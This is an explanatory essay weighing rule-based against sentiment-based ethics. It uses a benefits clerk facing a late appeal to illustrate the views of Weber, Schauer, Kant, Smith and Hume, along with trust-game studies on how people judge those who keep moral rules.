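# Rule-based and sentiment-based ethics: resistance to manipulation, rigidity and cruel rules

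## What rule-based and sentiment-based ethics are

Rule-based and sentiment-based ethics are two ways of settling moral questions. Someone using rules decides in advance what to do in a certain kind of situation and does it every time that situation comes up. Someone using sentiment judges each case by what they feel about it, such as pity, approval, disgust or a vague sense that something is wrong. Nearly everyone does some of both, so the debate is mostly about which should take priority when they conflict.

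Suppose a benefits office allows sixty days to appeal against a refused claim. On day sixty-three, a woman comes to the counter with a completed form. Her husband died two weeks ago, she is in tears, and without the money she will probably lose her flat. She asks the clerk to accept the form anyway.

Suppose a grieving woman submits a form 63 days into a process with a 60-day limit. A clerk who decides by the rule needs to know only the date, and refuses the form, perhaps kindly, perhaps after explaining what else she could apply for. A clerk who decides by sentiment feels sorry for her, notices that the three-day delay has caused the office no harm, and accepts the form. If the next late applicant is a man who shouts and has no excuse, this clerk may well send him away, and may not feel any need for a general principle that covers both cases.

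The sociologist Max Weber described both characters in the early twentieth century. In his *Bureaucracy*, the modern official works "without regard for persons", and people value the office for keeping love and hatred out of its business. Weber contrasted this official with the master of older societies, who was "moved by personal sympathy and favor, by grace and gratitude".

Real offices often mix the two. US Social Security officials work under a regulation, the eCFR's *Good cause for missing the deadline to request review*, which lists circumstances that may excuse a late request, such as serious illness, a death in the immediate family, a fire that destroyed important records, or wrong information from the agency. Under a list like that, the woman has a good chance. The clerk who accepts her form is still following a rule, because someone wrote the exception before she came in. But the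 list is open-ended, and "good cause" is what lawyers call a standard, a legal test that leaves some room for feeling because the decision-maker has to judge each case.

### Rules, feelings and intuitions

A rule is a general instruction, fixed before the case arises, about what to do whenever its stated conditions hold. "Take no forms after day sixty" is a rule because it applies to every form submitted after that day, unlike an order such as "take this woman's form," which applies only to hers.

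Frederick Schauer's "Rules and the Rule of Law" (1991) gives the most useful account of what it means to follow a rule. Each rule of the kind he discusses has a purpose, which it usually fits imperfectly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also stops some careful fifteen-year-olds and lets through some reckless adults. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog and, read literally, admits a bear. How people act in these cases shows whether they are following a rule. If a clerk waives a deadline whenever waiving it would serve the deadline's purpose just as well, the deadline is only a rule of thumb. A clerk who follows it as a rule still treats it as a reason to refuse a late submission in those cases.

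Schauer also describes an intermediate position, "rule-sensitive particularism", in which a clerk decides each case on its merits but counts the value of having a deadline among them. Such a clerk might worry that accepting one late form would make the next refusal harder to defend. Schauer treats all these ways of deciding as points on a continuum. None of them requires emotion, since a clerk could judge every case afresh by adding up harms and benefits. Deciding by sentiment is one way of deciding case by case, and the one that defenders of rules worry about most.

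A sentiment is a feeling, such as approval, disapproval, pity or disgust, that guides a moral judgment. Philosophers often use the word more broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) includes desires and even plans. Dislike alone is not enough, since people dislike many things, such as cold coffee, without thinking them wrong. *Moral Sentimentalism* makes this point against the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who explains moral judgments largely by quick feelings of liking and disliking.

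An intuition is a judgment that arrives without conscious reasoning. Haidt uses the word for any belief that the mind's fast, automatic processes produce. An intuition may involve a feeling, but it doesn't have to, and intuitionist philosophers hold that people can grasp some moral truths by intellect alone. Intuitions also don't always favour mercy. The clerk's immediate reaction to the woman might be that taking her form would be unfair to everyone who rushed to file on day fifty-nine.

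### Feeling with someone and caring about them

Empathy is feeling, or imagining from the inside, what another person feels. Sympathy is concern for another's welfare that moves one to help. The neuroscientist Tania Singer distinguishes "feeling with" someone from "feeling for" them in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025), where she usually calls this concern "compassion". The clerk empathises by feeling a pang of grief and knowing that it is the woman's, and sympathises by wanting her to be all right.

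The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* distinguishes two other reactions that look similar from across the counter. In emotional contagion, the clerk picks up the gloom of the waiting room and takes it for their own mood. In personal distress, the woman's crying simply makes the clerk feel bad. Singer notes that people in personal distress often want to get away from whatever is causing it. A clerk in that state might stamp the form to end the scene, or might just as easily pull down the shutter.

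Empathy can lead to sympathy, but each can occur without the other. A detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough for concern, and people who feel another's pain too strongly can end up unable to attend to that person at all. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that it is normal to be concerned about millions of malaria victims, but odd to speak of empathising with millions. *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* sets out Bloom's view and then disputes it, partly over the definition of empathy. Bloom takes empathy to mean actually feeling what one believes the other feels. The article holds instead that when a friend hits a thumb with a hammer, the empathiser only imagines the pain, more or less vividly.

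The vocabulary has also changed over time, which causes confusion. "Empathy" entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener used it to translate the German *Einfühlung*. David Hume and Adam Smith had used "sympathy" for the sharing of feelings, so an eighteenth-century sentence praising sympathy may be about what is now called empathy. Modern experimenters add to the confusion because they often measure empathy by asking people how concerned they feel.

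Antipathy is dislike or disgust towards a person or practice, whether or not that person or practice harms anyone. Like pity, it is a sentiment. Suppose the partner the woman lost was another woman, and the clerk finds that disgusting. A clerk who has decided to go by feeling now has a strong feeling in favour of refusing, and anyone who recommends trusting sentiment needs to explain why the pity should count and the disgust should not.

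### Three separate questions

People who argue about rules and feelings are often answering different questions. One is what makes an act right, another is how anyone comes to know that it is right, and a third is how a person should decide what to do under time pressure.

According to deontological theories, some acts are required or forbidden even when doing otherwise would have better results. Act-consequentialists think an act is wrong if some available alternative would have done more good. Rule-consequentialists think acts are right when they follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

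Act-consequentialists almost never want the clerk to work out the results of taking this particular form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003). The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes the theory of rightness from what *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020) calls a moral decision procedure, meaning a belief about how best to make moral decisions together with a disposition to make them that way. Calculating the results of each act is usually a poor procedure because people lack information, calculation takes time, self-interest biases their estimates, and nobody could trust a neighbour who might break a promise whenever doing so seemed to bring better results. So a clerk can believe that only results make acts right and still go by the deadline. George Berkeley, arguably the first rule-consequentialist, used rules both to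 define right action and to guide decisions. He wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should settle what the rules are, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

Sentimentalism is the view that emotions are fundamental to morality. Kauppinen's *Sentimentalism* (2012) divides it into four claims: that emotions explain people's moral judgments, that moral judgments consist of emotions or of beliefs about them, that moral facts depend on what causes or merits an emotional response, and that emotions are a basic source of moral knowledge. A philosopher can accept some of these claims and reject others, and none of them determines what a person should do in a particular case.

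Hume is the standard example. He traced moral approval to sympathy but classed justice among the "artificial" virtues. The original text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) explains these as human inventions that people approve of because they have good consequences on the whole. Someone who agrees with Hume about where morality comes from can therefore tell the clerk to keep to the deadline. Conversely, a person might think that reason alone reveals moral truth but must judge each case afresh, without fixed rules.

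Defenders of rules and defenders of sentiment disagree mainly about how to decide what to do. They can't entirely set aside the question of what makes an act right, because anyone who calls a rule cruel needs some ground for saying so other than the rule itself.

### Moral rules, laws and religious commands

The clerk's deadline is a law, "don't deceive the bereaved" is a moral rule, and "keep the Sabbath" is a religious command. All three are general instructions, but they differ in who issues them and how they can be changed.

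Legislatures, agencies and courts can make laws and undo them, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this power part of his account of what law is. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguished rules that impose duties from rules that give people the power to create or vary duties. According to EBSCO's summary, *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart*, he argued that a society with only duty-imposing rules would have trouble adjusting them when circumstances changed. The Social Security regulation on late requests, which dates from August 1980 and was amended in January 1994, is an example of this power in use.

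Nobody issues a moral rule, and no body can repeal one. Even small children, as Kauppinen reports, treat hurting someone as wrong whatever the people in charge say, while they treat rules about dress as depending on authority, time and place. What can change is which moral rules people accept, and that usually happens slowly and without a date anyone could name. (Whether the moral truth changes along with opinion is a question about what makes acts right, and philosophers disagree about it.)

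Believers hold that a religious command comes from God, and they receive it through scripture, prophets or clergy. A parliament can't amend it, so it can change only through reinterpretation or a new claim to revelation. Weber's example of reinterpretation is the rabbis of the Talmud, who answered new questions while staying strictly within tradition. His example of new revelation is the prophet who breaks with tradition on the pattern "It is written, but I say unto you". Weber also used the term "kadi-justice", after the Islamic judge, for deciding each case on its own ethical merits, but he conceded that the historical kadi was bound to sacred tradition and often interpreted it very formalistically.

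The categories overlap. According to Hart's *Justice and Morality*, followers of Thomas Aquinas believe that moral principles come from God but that human reason can discover them without revelation. They also believe that a human law that conflicts with these principles is not valid law. A state can also enact a religious command as a statute. If it later repeals the statute, the legal penalty ends, but believers may still regard the command as binding.

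### The disputed claims

Defenders of rules say that rules make people harder to manipulate. Suppose the woman at the counter is lying about her husband's death and has learned that tears work on this clerk. Tears wouldn't sway a clerk who looks only at the date, so she would have to forge the date instead. A way of deciding is called resilient if irrelevant feelings or deliberate pressure don't change its verdict.

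A related claim is that empathy distorts moral judgment. The clerk sees the woman crying but not the fifty claimants who sent letters, some of whom are worse off. Critics such as the philosopher Jesse Prinz hold that empathy is partial by nature. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, answers that this objection is much weaker against empathy that people have learned to regulate. Neither side denies that emotions influence moral judgment, but they dispute how far the influence reaches and whether to welcome it, as Kauppinen (2022) puts it in *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?*

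Critics of rules begin with rigidity, meaning that a rule doesn't bend even when following it defeats its purpose or does serious wrong. If the deadline exists so that the office can close old files, refusing a form three days late does very little for that purpose, and the woman may lose her home. Defenders can reply that the rule should have an exception for bereavement. Exceptions help with the cases people foresee, but Schauer points out that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can go wrong in circumstances nobody imagined when writing it.

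The other charge against rules is codified cruelty, meaning serious and unjustified harm that a rule, law or scripture requires or permits. It differs from rigidity because the rule may be working exactly as its makers intended. Hart's example in *Justice and Morality* is a law that bans people from public parks because of their colour. Officials could administer it justly, punishing only people who really broke it and only after a fair trial, and the law would still be unjust. Formalism, the practice of deciding by the stated law alone regardless of feelings about the parties, gives such officials no reason to stop. Critics conclude that the habit that protects a clerk from being swayed by faked distress also leads the clerk to ignore real distress. Defenders of rules answer that the fault lies in what the particular rule requires, and that its makers may well have written it out of antipathy.

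## The case for following rules

Most defenders of rules concede that a rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, but they argue that people are bad at telling when, especially if they want something themselves or someone is crying in front of them. Immanuel Kant, Adam Smith and David Hume all argued along these lines in the eighteenth century. Smith and Hume also thought that morality comes from feeling, so a low opinion of sympathy doesn't explain their support for rules.

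### Kant on sympathy

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes people who enjoy making others happy and have no vain or selfish motive. He calls their actions right and even "amiable", but denies that they have "true moral worth". In Thomas Abbott's translation, such actions deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Readers have found this cold ever since, and the poet Friedrich Schiller wrote a joking verse about a man who worries that he can't be virtuous because he likes helping his friends.

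Kant objects that sympathy leads to right acts by luck. He compares it to the love of honour, which also produces good acts when what is honourable happens to be useful. If a motive doesn't include concern for whether an act is right, its agreement with morality is "only very contingent and uncertain".

Sympathy can run out. Kant imagines a kind man whose own grief has left him unmoved by other people's troubles, though he can still help them. If he helped only out of sympathy, he will now stop. If he helps anyway because he thinks he ought to, his act has the moral worth that Kant thinks his earlier help lacked. A benefits clerk who relies on pity has the same problem in the week after a bereavement or at the end of a long shift.

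Sympathy can also lead people to help the wrong person. The philosopher Barbara Herman gave the best-known example in "On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty" (1981). Late at night, someone sees a stranger struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum and helps out of sympathy. The stranger may well be a thief. The helper's sympathy is real, but it doesn't prompt them to ask whether helping is right.

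Acting from duty is different from following a rule, so none of this yet supports fixed rules like a sixty-day deadline. Kant connects the two with his test of whether a person could will the principle behind an act as a law for everyone. Someone who makes a false promise to get a loan wants promising to continue, since the trick works only while other people keep their word, but also wants an exception, "just for this time only". Kant thought people make such exceptions for themselves whenever they knowingly act wrongly, and he opposed exceptions so strictly that he forbade lying even to a murderer.

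His argument against sympathy is weaker as a comparison with duty, because a sense of duty can also fade, and people can feel bound by a bad rule as easily as they can pity a thief.

### Smith on self-deceit

Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) starts from feeling. People judge an act by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and correct for their own bias by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. But as AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* (2021) explains, Smith came to doubt that this works when it matters most. Someone who badly wants to do a thing can't see it as a spectator would until the passion has passed, when it's too late. Even then, Smith adds, people often avoid looking because thinking badly of oneself is unpleasant. He called this self-deceit the "fatal weakness of mankind" and "the source of half the disorders of human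 life".

General rules are the remedy, and people form them by watching others. They see someone do something ugly, hear others condemn it, and resolve never to provoke that disgust themselves. Smith's example is a man in a rage who feels that his enemy's death would be small compensation for his injury. He might kill if he acted on that feeling alone, but he has seen how revenge looks when other people take it and has already made it a rule not to do such things. He formed the rule by calmly judging other people, and he can apply it to himself when he is angry. Smith thought that without a regard for such rules, "there is no man whose conduct can be much depended upon".

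Smith calls the rules of gratitude, friendship and charity "loose and inaccurate" and says they have so many exceptions that a person has to go largely by feeling. He compares them to a critic's advice on writing elegantly, and the rules of justice to grammar. As AdamSmithWorks reads him, people can generally trust their kind feelings and need duty only to restrain the excesses, but they should act on anger and resentment entirely from a sense of duty. This partly answers the worry about antipathy, because Smith wants the firmest rules where feelings are hostile.

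In matters of justice, Smith most admired the person who "refines the least", meaning the one who follows the rules without looking for exceptions. He thought a man often becomes a villain when he begins, "even in his own heart, to chicane in this manner", arguing that because the rules exist to stop people hurting each other, he may break one when nobody gets hurt. Smith's thief reasons that a rich man will never miss the money, and his adulterer reasons that the husband will never find out. A clerk who reconsiders what the deadline is for every time a form is late is reasoning in the same way, though usually with better motives.

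Comparing oneself with others corrects a person's bias in their own favour, but not a bias that everyone around them shares. If a whole town finds a harmless practice disgusting, each resident feels disgust, hears the neighbours agree and forms a rule against it. AdamSmithWorks notes that on Smith's account different societies may well end up with different rules, and that people can become so attached to theirs that they attribute them to God. Smith warned that false religion could badly distort people's sense of duty.

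### Hume on inflexible justice

Hume's case for rules begins with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* describes as people's "limited generosity." They care about others, but much more about family and friends than about strangers. That is enough to hold a small group together but not to support trade or trust between people who don't know each other, so people invented rules about property and promises.

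In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume illustrates the appeal of judging case by case with an old story about Cyrus, the future king of Persia. As a boy, Cyrus had to settle a dispute over two coats. He gave the long one to the tall boy and the short one to the short boy, which suited them both. His tutor scolded him, because the question was who owned the coats. Hume comments that Cyrus looked only at the case before him and had yet to learn the "general, inflexible rules" that keep the peace.

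Hume acknowledged that following rules inflexibly can do harm. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* he imagines a good man who acts justly by returning a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", but leaves the public worse off. "A single act of justice is frequently contrary to public interest", he wrote, but he argued that nobody can do without the whole system of such acts. If people settled questions of property by looking at the character and circumstances of everyone involved, their greed and favouritism would soon produce chaos.

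The *Enquiry* explains why making an exception to a rule can do more damage than it seems to. It compares benevolence to a wall, which rises a little with each added stone, and justice to a vault, in which each stone would fall without the others. A kind act does good whatever other people do, but keeping a promise to a miser is useful mainly because it is part of a general practice of keeping promises. Rule-consequentialists later based a theory of right action on a similar idea.

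The argument fits some rules much better than others. Deadlines, contracts and titles to land are valuable because other people rely on them, and exceptions weaken that reliance. It is hard to see how a town would weaken any similar reliance by no longer punishing a private practice that harms no one. Even for property, Hume thought the strict laws of justice lapse in extreme conditions such as a shipwreck or a famine, when obeying them would mean dying rather than taking someone else's food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also held that people may overthrow a government so oppressive that it no longer provides the peace and security they need from it.

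### Schauer on entrenched generalisations

Frederick Schauer gave the argument for following rules its modern form in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). In his example, a restaurant's "no dogs" rule might begin with one dog that annoyed the customers. To prevent a repeat, the owner has to decide which of the dog's features to generalise from. The dog was black, but black things don't usually annoy diners and dogs quite often do, so the owner bans dogs.

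In conversation, people revise generalisations all the time. Someone might say that dogs are a nuisance in restaurants, then make an exception for a guide dog asleep under a table. Schauer calls a rule an entrenched generalisation, meaning that people keep applying it even where it doesn't fit.

Schauer accepts that a perfect decision-maker would therefore do better without rules. Rules make sense for decision-makers who make mistakes. Following a rule leads to errors where its generalisation doesn't fit, but people also make errors when they decide for themselves where it fits. Which errors are worse depends on who is deciding and what pressures they face. An experienced official with plenty of time might decide well without rules, but a tired one facing a queue of skilled liars probably wouldn't.

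Schauer adds that people can plan around a rule and officials can apply one quickly. He also says rules distribute power, because an official who must follow one can't decide the matter personally. He doesn't think entrenchment has to be absolute. A clerk can refuse a late form despite ordinary reasons to accept it, but still accept it if the reason is overwhelming.

### How a rule protects the person who follows it

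Suppose again that the woman comes to the counter on day sixty-three. Whoever chose the sixty-day limit did so without knowing that she would be late, or who she was. They had no tears to respond to and no one in particular to please or punish. The clerk has all of this to deal with, and the advantage of a rule is that someone made the decision before the pressure arrived. (Pressure can move to an earlier stage, of course. Lobbyists have no reason to cry at the counter if they can help to write the deadline.)

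In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described what he called exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, Ann has to decide on an investment late at night after an exhausting day. She turns it down without working out whether it is any good, because she doesn't trust her judgment when she is this tired.

A clerk who treats the sixty-day deadline in Raz's way leaves the woman's tears out of the decision. This makes the clerk much harder to manipulate. If the deadline were only a strong reason to refuse, a sadder story or a better performance might eventually outweigh it. When the clerk excludes stories altogether, improving the story achieves nothing. The clerk also excludes true stories, so this protection has a drawback whenever the woman is telling the truth.

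Finally, other people can see whether the clerk kept the rule. A supervisor can compare the date on the form with the date on the decision, but cannot check whether the clerk felt the right amount of pity. The rule also helps the clerk, who can hardly take a bribe or favour a friend without noticing that the date is wrong. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, suggest that strict moral rules leave less "wiggle room" for excuses. Someone who says that lying is always wrong looks like a hypocrite after a single lie, while someone who approves of lies that do enough good can nearly always find some good that a lie did. An honest person therefore gives up little by endorsing the strict rule, but a dishonest person risks a good deal. If so, people should be able to use such endorsements to help judge whom to trust.

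### Do people trust those who keep moral rules?

Everett and colleagues tested whether people respond to these declarations. They used the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a man named Adam pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. American participants read a supposed partner's opinion of it. One partner thought Adam should push the stranger, since saving five lives is better than saving one, and the other thought he shouldn't, since "killing people is just wrong, even if it has good consequences".

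Participants then played a trust game, in which an investor receives a small sum and can send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters multiply the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return, so sending more shows more trust. In the version with real money, each of 144 participants played with only one partner. Those paired with the partner who refused to push sent 59% of their money, while those paired with the one who would have pushed sent 40%. In a hypothetical version with 219 people, the figures were 63% and 40%.

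About seven in ten participants opposed pushing, so they may simply have trusted people who agreed with them. Everett and colleagues checked this and found that the minority who favoured pushing mostly showed no preference between the partners. If only agreement mattered, they would have preferred the partner who agreed with them.

Later experiments in the same series make it doubtful that people admire rule-following for its own sake. The gap shrank, to 67% against 56%, when Adam would drop the stranger through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. It disappeared when Adam would divert the trolley onto a side track where one worker stood, which made the death a side effect rather than the means of saving the five. In a larger experiment, with 740 people, 70% of those who read about the footbridge wanted the partner who refused to push, but 64% of those who read about the side track wanted the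 partner who would divert the trolley.

In the most relevant case, a badly injured soldier is caught in a trap and begs his leader not to leave him for the enemy, who will torture him to death. The 145 participants entrusted 64% of their money to a partner who would kill the soldier and 51% to a partner who said that killing is just wrong. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier explicitly asked either to die or to live, and participants trusted the partner more if the partner's answer respected his wish. In a press release carried by Newswise, Pizarro said people like rule-keepers because such rules demand respect for other people's wishes, not because people are fond of sticklers.

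Participants also rated a partner who would push as more moral when that partner described the decision as very difficult rather than easy. Scientific American's *Why We Love Moral Rigidity* reported that people trusted such partners more, too. But in the paper, the rise in trust ratings wasn't statistically significant, and admitting difficulty made no reliable difference to the money.

The basic footbridge result has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reports two experiments in China. In the first, 159 people entrusted an average of 6.89 tokens out of 10 to a partner who rejected pushing and 3.73 to one who approved. Both groups had given just under 6 to a partner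 they knew nothing about, so a partner received about one token more for rejecting pushing and about two fewer for approving of it. The gap was again smaller when the dilemma involved flipping a switch to make the stranger fall.

*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021) surveyed 23,929 people in 22 countries about leaders in the COVID-19 pandemic. Leaders lost trust if they endorsed harming some people to help more, but gained it if they endorsed caring about everyone's welfare equally, which is also a utilitarian idea. So people seem to distrust using others much more than they distrust thinking about consequences in general.

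*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) poses the biggest challenge. The researchers wrote 32 versions of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, where a doctor can save several patients by letting the gas reach one soldier. They analysed data from 930 people after excluding a third of their sample, mainly over one confusingly worded question, but the conclusions were the same with everyone included. Participants trusted partners who shared their view of the dilemma, whichever view it was, and distrusted the others. Since most participants favoured sacrificing the soldier, partners who favoured it were trusted more overall. Bostyn and colleagues also found this pattern in their own pilot data on the footbridge dilemma, which casts doubt on the earlier finding that agreement didn't explain the results.

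Trusting people who refuse the sacrifice would still make sense if they behaved better than those who accept it. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) tested this with real money in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*. Investors again trusted refusers more, transferring 69.2% of their money to them and 57.7% to accepters. But refusers returned 33.2% of what they received, and accepters returned 34.4%. In a second experiment, observers expected refusers to give more to a stranger, but they didn't. The comparison of returns involved only 72 people and very small sums, so it could have missed a modest difference. Capraro and colleagues also cite another team's study in which refusers said they would contribute more to a shared pot, but the money in that game was imaginary.

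In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the intuitive explanation for the trust effect: someone who weighs consequences might one day decide to break the rule in dealing with you. That may be part of it, but Everett and colleagues offer a second explanation, that refusing to push a man to his death also shows empathy and a horror of doing harm. Most people who refuse probably feel that horror. The experiments can't separate trust in rules from trust in decent feelings, so defenders of sentiment could cite much of the result as support for their own view.

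### When a strict rule does better than a judge

A made-up example shows how much the case for rules depends on the numbers. Suppose 100 people ask for an exemption from a rule, and 10 deserve it. Wrongly refusing an exemption does 3 units of harm, and wrongly granting one does 1 unit.

An office that applies the rule strictly refuses all 100 applicants, including the 10 who deserve an exemption. Each wrong refusal does 3 units of harm, for a total of 30. A judge who goes by sympathy grants exemptions to 9 of the 10 deserving applicants and to 20% of the other 90. The one wrong refusal does 3 units of harm and the 18 wrong grants do 1 each, for a total of 21, so the judge does less harm than the office.

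Now suppose petitioners learn what moves this judge. They bring photographs of their children, or hire someone who knows which stories work. The judge still recognises 9 of the 10 deserving people but now gives exemptions to 40% of the other 90. The 36 wrong grants and one wrong refusal cause 39 units of harm, compared with 30 under the strict rule. The judge and the strict rule do equal harm when the judge exempts 30% of the undeserving, because the harm from those 27 wrong grants offsets the 27 units prevented by helping 9 deserving people.

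| Situation | Cost of the strict rule | Cost of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deserve exemption, judge wrongly grants 20% of the rest | 30 | 21 |
| 10 deserve exemption, judge wrongly grants 40% of the rest | 30 | 39 |
| All 100 deserve exemption, judge grants 90% | 300 | 30 |

This is the simplest form of the argument from manipulation. It is a good argument, but it depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If a wrong refusal does 4 units of harm instead of 3, the strict rule and the manipulated judge both do 40 units of harm. Experiments on judges would be needed to show whether petitioners can shift a judge this far. The calculation also leaves out some advantages of rules, such as saving the time that hearings take and letting people know in advance where they stand.

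In the last row of the table, only the rule is different: it is now unjust, and all 100 people deserve an exemption. Applying it strictly does 300 units of harm. A judge who grants 90% of the exemptions makes 10 wrong refusals, which do 30 units of harm. Manipulation even helps in this case, because no exemption can be granted wrongly, and a petitioner who learns to cry convincingly prevents a wrong refusal.

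So the argument assumes that the rule is right in most cases, and with these figures it must be right in a large majority. If both judges still recognise 90% of the deserving, the strict rule beats the manipulated judge only when no more than 12 of the 100 deserve an exemption, and the unmanipulated judge only when no more than 6 do. Officials apply a rule more reliably, whatever it requires, when it is decided in advance, excludes appeals to feeling and makes breaches obvious, but these features don't keep the rule within those limits. An official who won't listen to stories also loses one of the main ways of finding out that the rule is hurting people.

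Defenders of rules can fairly object that the judge in the example can only show mercy. Even a judge who despised the petitioners and granted just 10 exemptions would cut the unjust rule's harm from 300 to 270. Real officials who go by feeling can also punish, and some will want to punish people who have broken no rule. A requirement that officials punish only what a published law forbids may be the best protection available to someone whose neighbours dislike them, as long as the law doesn't forbid what that person does.

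## The case for trusting sympathy

Hume and Smith wanted firm rules for property and justice, but both thought moral judgment begins with sympathy, by which they meant roughly what people now call empathy. They also knew that sympathy favours friends over strangers, and much of their moral theory is about how people correct for this. Neither recommended acting on whatever feeling is strongest at the moment.

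### How sympathy produces approval

In the *Treatise* section *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume compares people's minds to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves, the others move too. His example is surgery, which in his day was done without anaesthetic. He says he would feel pity and terror before the operation began, from watching the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons.

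Nobody can observe another person's feeling directly. Hume observes the causes or effects of a patient's fear, such as the hot irons or a scream, and infers the fear, so at first he has only an idea of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the idea becomes a feeling. In Hume's theory, ideas and feelings differ only in vividness. People always have an extremely vivid awareness of themselves, and some of that vividness passes to whatever they associate with themselves. The patient is nearby and has a body much like Hume's, so Hume's idea of the patient's fear becomes vivid enough to frighten him.

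Moral approval works the same way. When people think about a trait such as generosity, they imagine those who benefit from it, and approval is the pleasure they share with them. Disapproval is the discomfort they share with people whom a trait hurts. Hume thought this also explained why people approve of justice in distant countries, where they have nothing to gain from it. On his account, even a clerk's respect for a deadline comes from sympathy for the people whom deadlines help.

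This is the sentimentalists' main reason for thinking that rules can't be the whole of morality. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* explains, a being that was completely indifferent to other people's suffering and well-being would have no preference about what happened to them. Such a being could follow a rule perfectly well, but would have no reason to choose a kind rule over a cruel one. (Kant would disagree, since he thought reason could test a principle by asking whether everyone could follow it.)

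### Hume's general point of view

Hume raised an objection to his own theory that approval comes from sympathy. People sympathise less with foreigners than with their countrymen, so if the theory is right, their approval should also weaken with distance. Yet they admire the same qualities equally in China and in England.

Hume replied that people correct for distance, as they do with eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure from twenty paces away, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. When people judge character, they likewise ignore their own position and adopt "steady and general points of view". Hume might feel more warmly towards a hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. He knows how much he would have admired Brutus if he had known him equally well.

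Someone who takes up the general point of view sets aside their own interests but still sympathises, mainly with the people who deal with the person they are judging. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a professor gives a favourite student an A for poor work. The student is pleased, but an honest student wouldn't call that pleasure moral approval. People also correct for luck. "Virtue in rags is still virtue", Hume wrote. A generous person locked in a dungeon can't help anybody, but people admire the generosity anyway because they know what it would normally do.

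A benefits clerk who took up this point of view would think about how accepting late forms affects everyone who deals with the office, including people who applied by post. The clerk would still consider the woman's need, but would set aside the extra pity that comes from seeing her cry a metre away.

Hume admitted that the correction often changes what people say more than what they feel. He wrote that people seldom "heartily love what lies at a distance from them" and that their passions don't readily follow their judgment. So a clerk may know that the tears shouldn't count and still let them sway the decision.

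Scholars also disagree about why anyone should treat the general point of view as authoritative. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argues that it prevents the conflicts that would arise if everyone judged from their own position, while Rachel Cohon argues that it is the point of view most likely to produce true moral beliefs. The difference matters if a whole town agrees on something cruel. Agreement would prevent conflict among the people who agree, but it wouldn't make them right. Hume's method requires more than agreement. A fair judge of a slave-owner's character has to sympathise with the people who deal with the slave-owner, including the slaves, and few people in a slave-owning town are likely to have done so.

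### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith also compares moral judgment with eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seems no bigger than his small window. He can compare its size with the room's only by imagining himself equally far from both. Similarly, he thinks that when two people's interests conflict, each has to look at the matter through the eyes of a third person with no connection to either.

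Smith imagines that an earthquake swallows up China. A humane European who hears the news expresses sorrow, reflects on how uncertain life is, perhaps wonders about the effect on trade, and then sleeps soundly. If he expected to lose his little finger the next day, he wouldn't sleep at all. But he would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million people die to save it. Smith asks why, given that the man's feelings about his finger are so much stronger.

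Surprisingly for a sentimentalist, Smith says that the man is held back by "reason, principle, conscience", which he also calls "the man within", rather than by "the soft power of humanity". A few lines later he describes this as a kind of love, for what is honourable and for the dignity of one's own character. The man restrains himself because he wants to deserve an impartial observer's approval, and would despise himself if he didn't. A defender of rules could happily quote much of this passage, but Smith's observer has feelings and approves by sympathising, not by consulting a list of duties.

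In *Smith contra Slote*, the political theorist Michael Frazer breaks the process of judging by sympathy into steps. A spectator first imagines being the other person in that person's situation, with their history and temperament. The spectator then reacts emotionally, compares this reaction with the other person's actual one, and approves to the extent that the two match. People can judge themselves the same way, by asking whether an impartial spectator would go along with what they are doing or share their approval or disgust.

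This gives sentimentalists a way to treat pity and antipathy differently. A clerk who is disgusted that the bereaved woman's partner was also a woman can ask whether a spectator with no stake in the matter, who had really imagined being her, would also feel disgusted. But the clerk has to imagine this spectator, and may well imagine one with the same upbringing as the clerk. Frazer concedes that Smith never adequately explains how to imagine being someone very different from oneself.

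Smith thought people could feel too much for others. He made fun of "whining and melancholy moralists" who think nobody should be happy while others suffer, and argued that worrying about people we can neither help nor harm does them no good. In *Of the Character of Virtue*, he also claimed that only people who cared above all about the impartial spectator's feelings had ever stayed prudent, just and kind for long. His general rules are a backup for people who are too angry or greedy to consult the spectator honestly.

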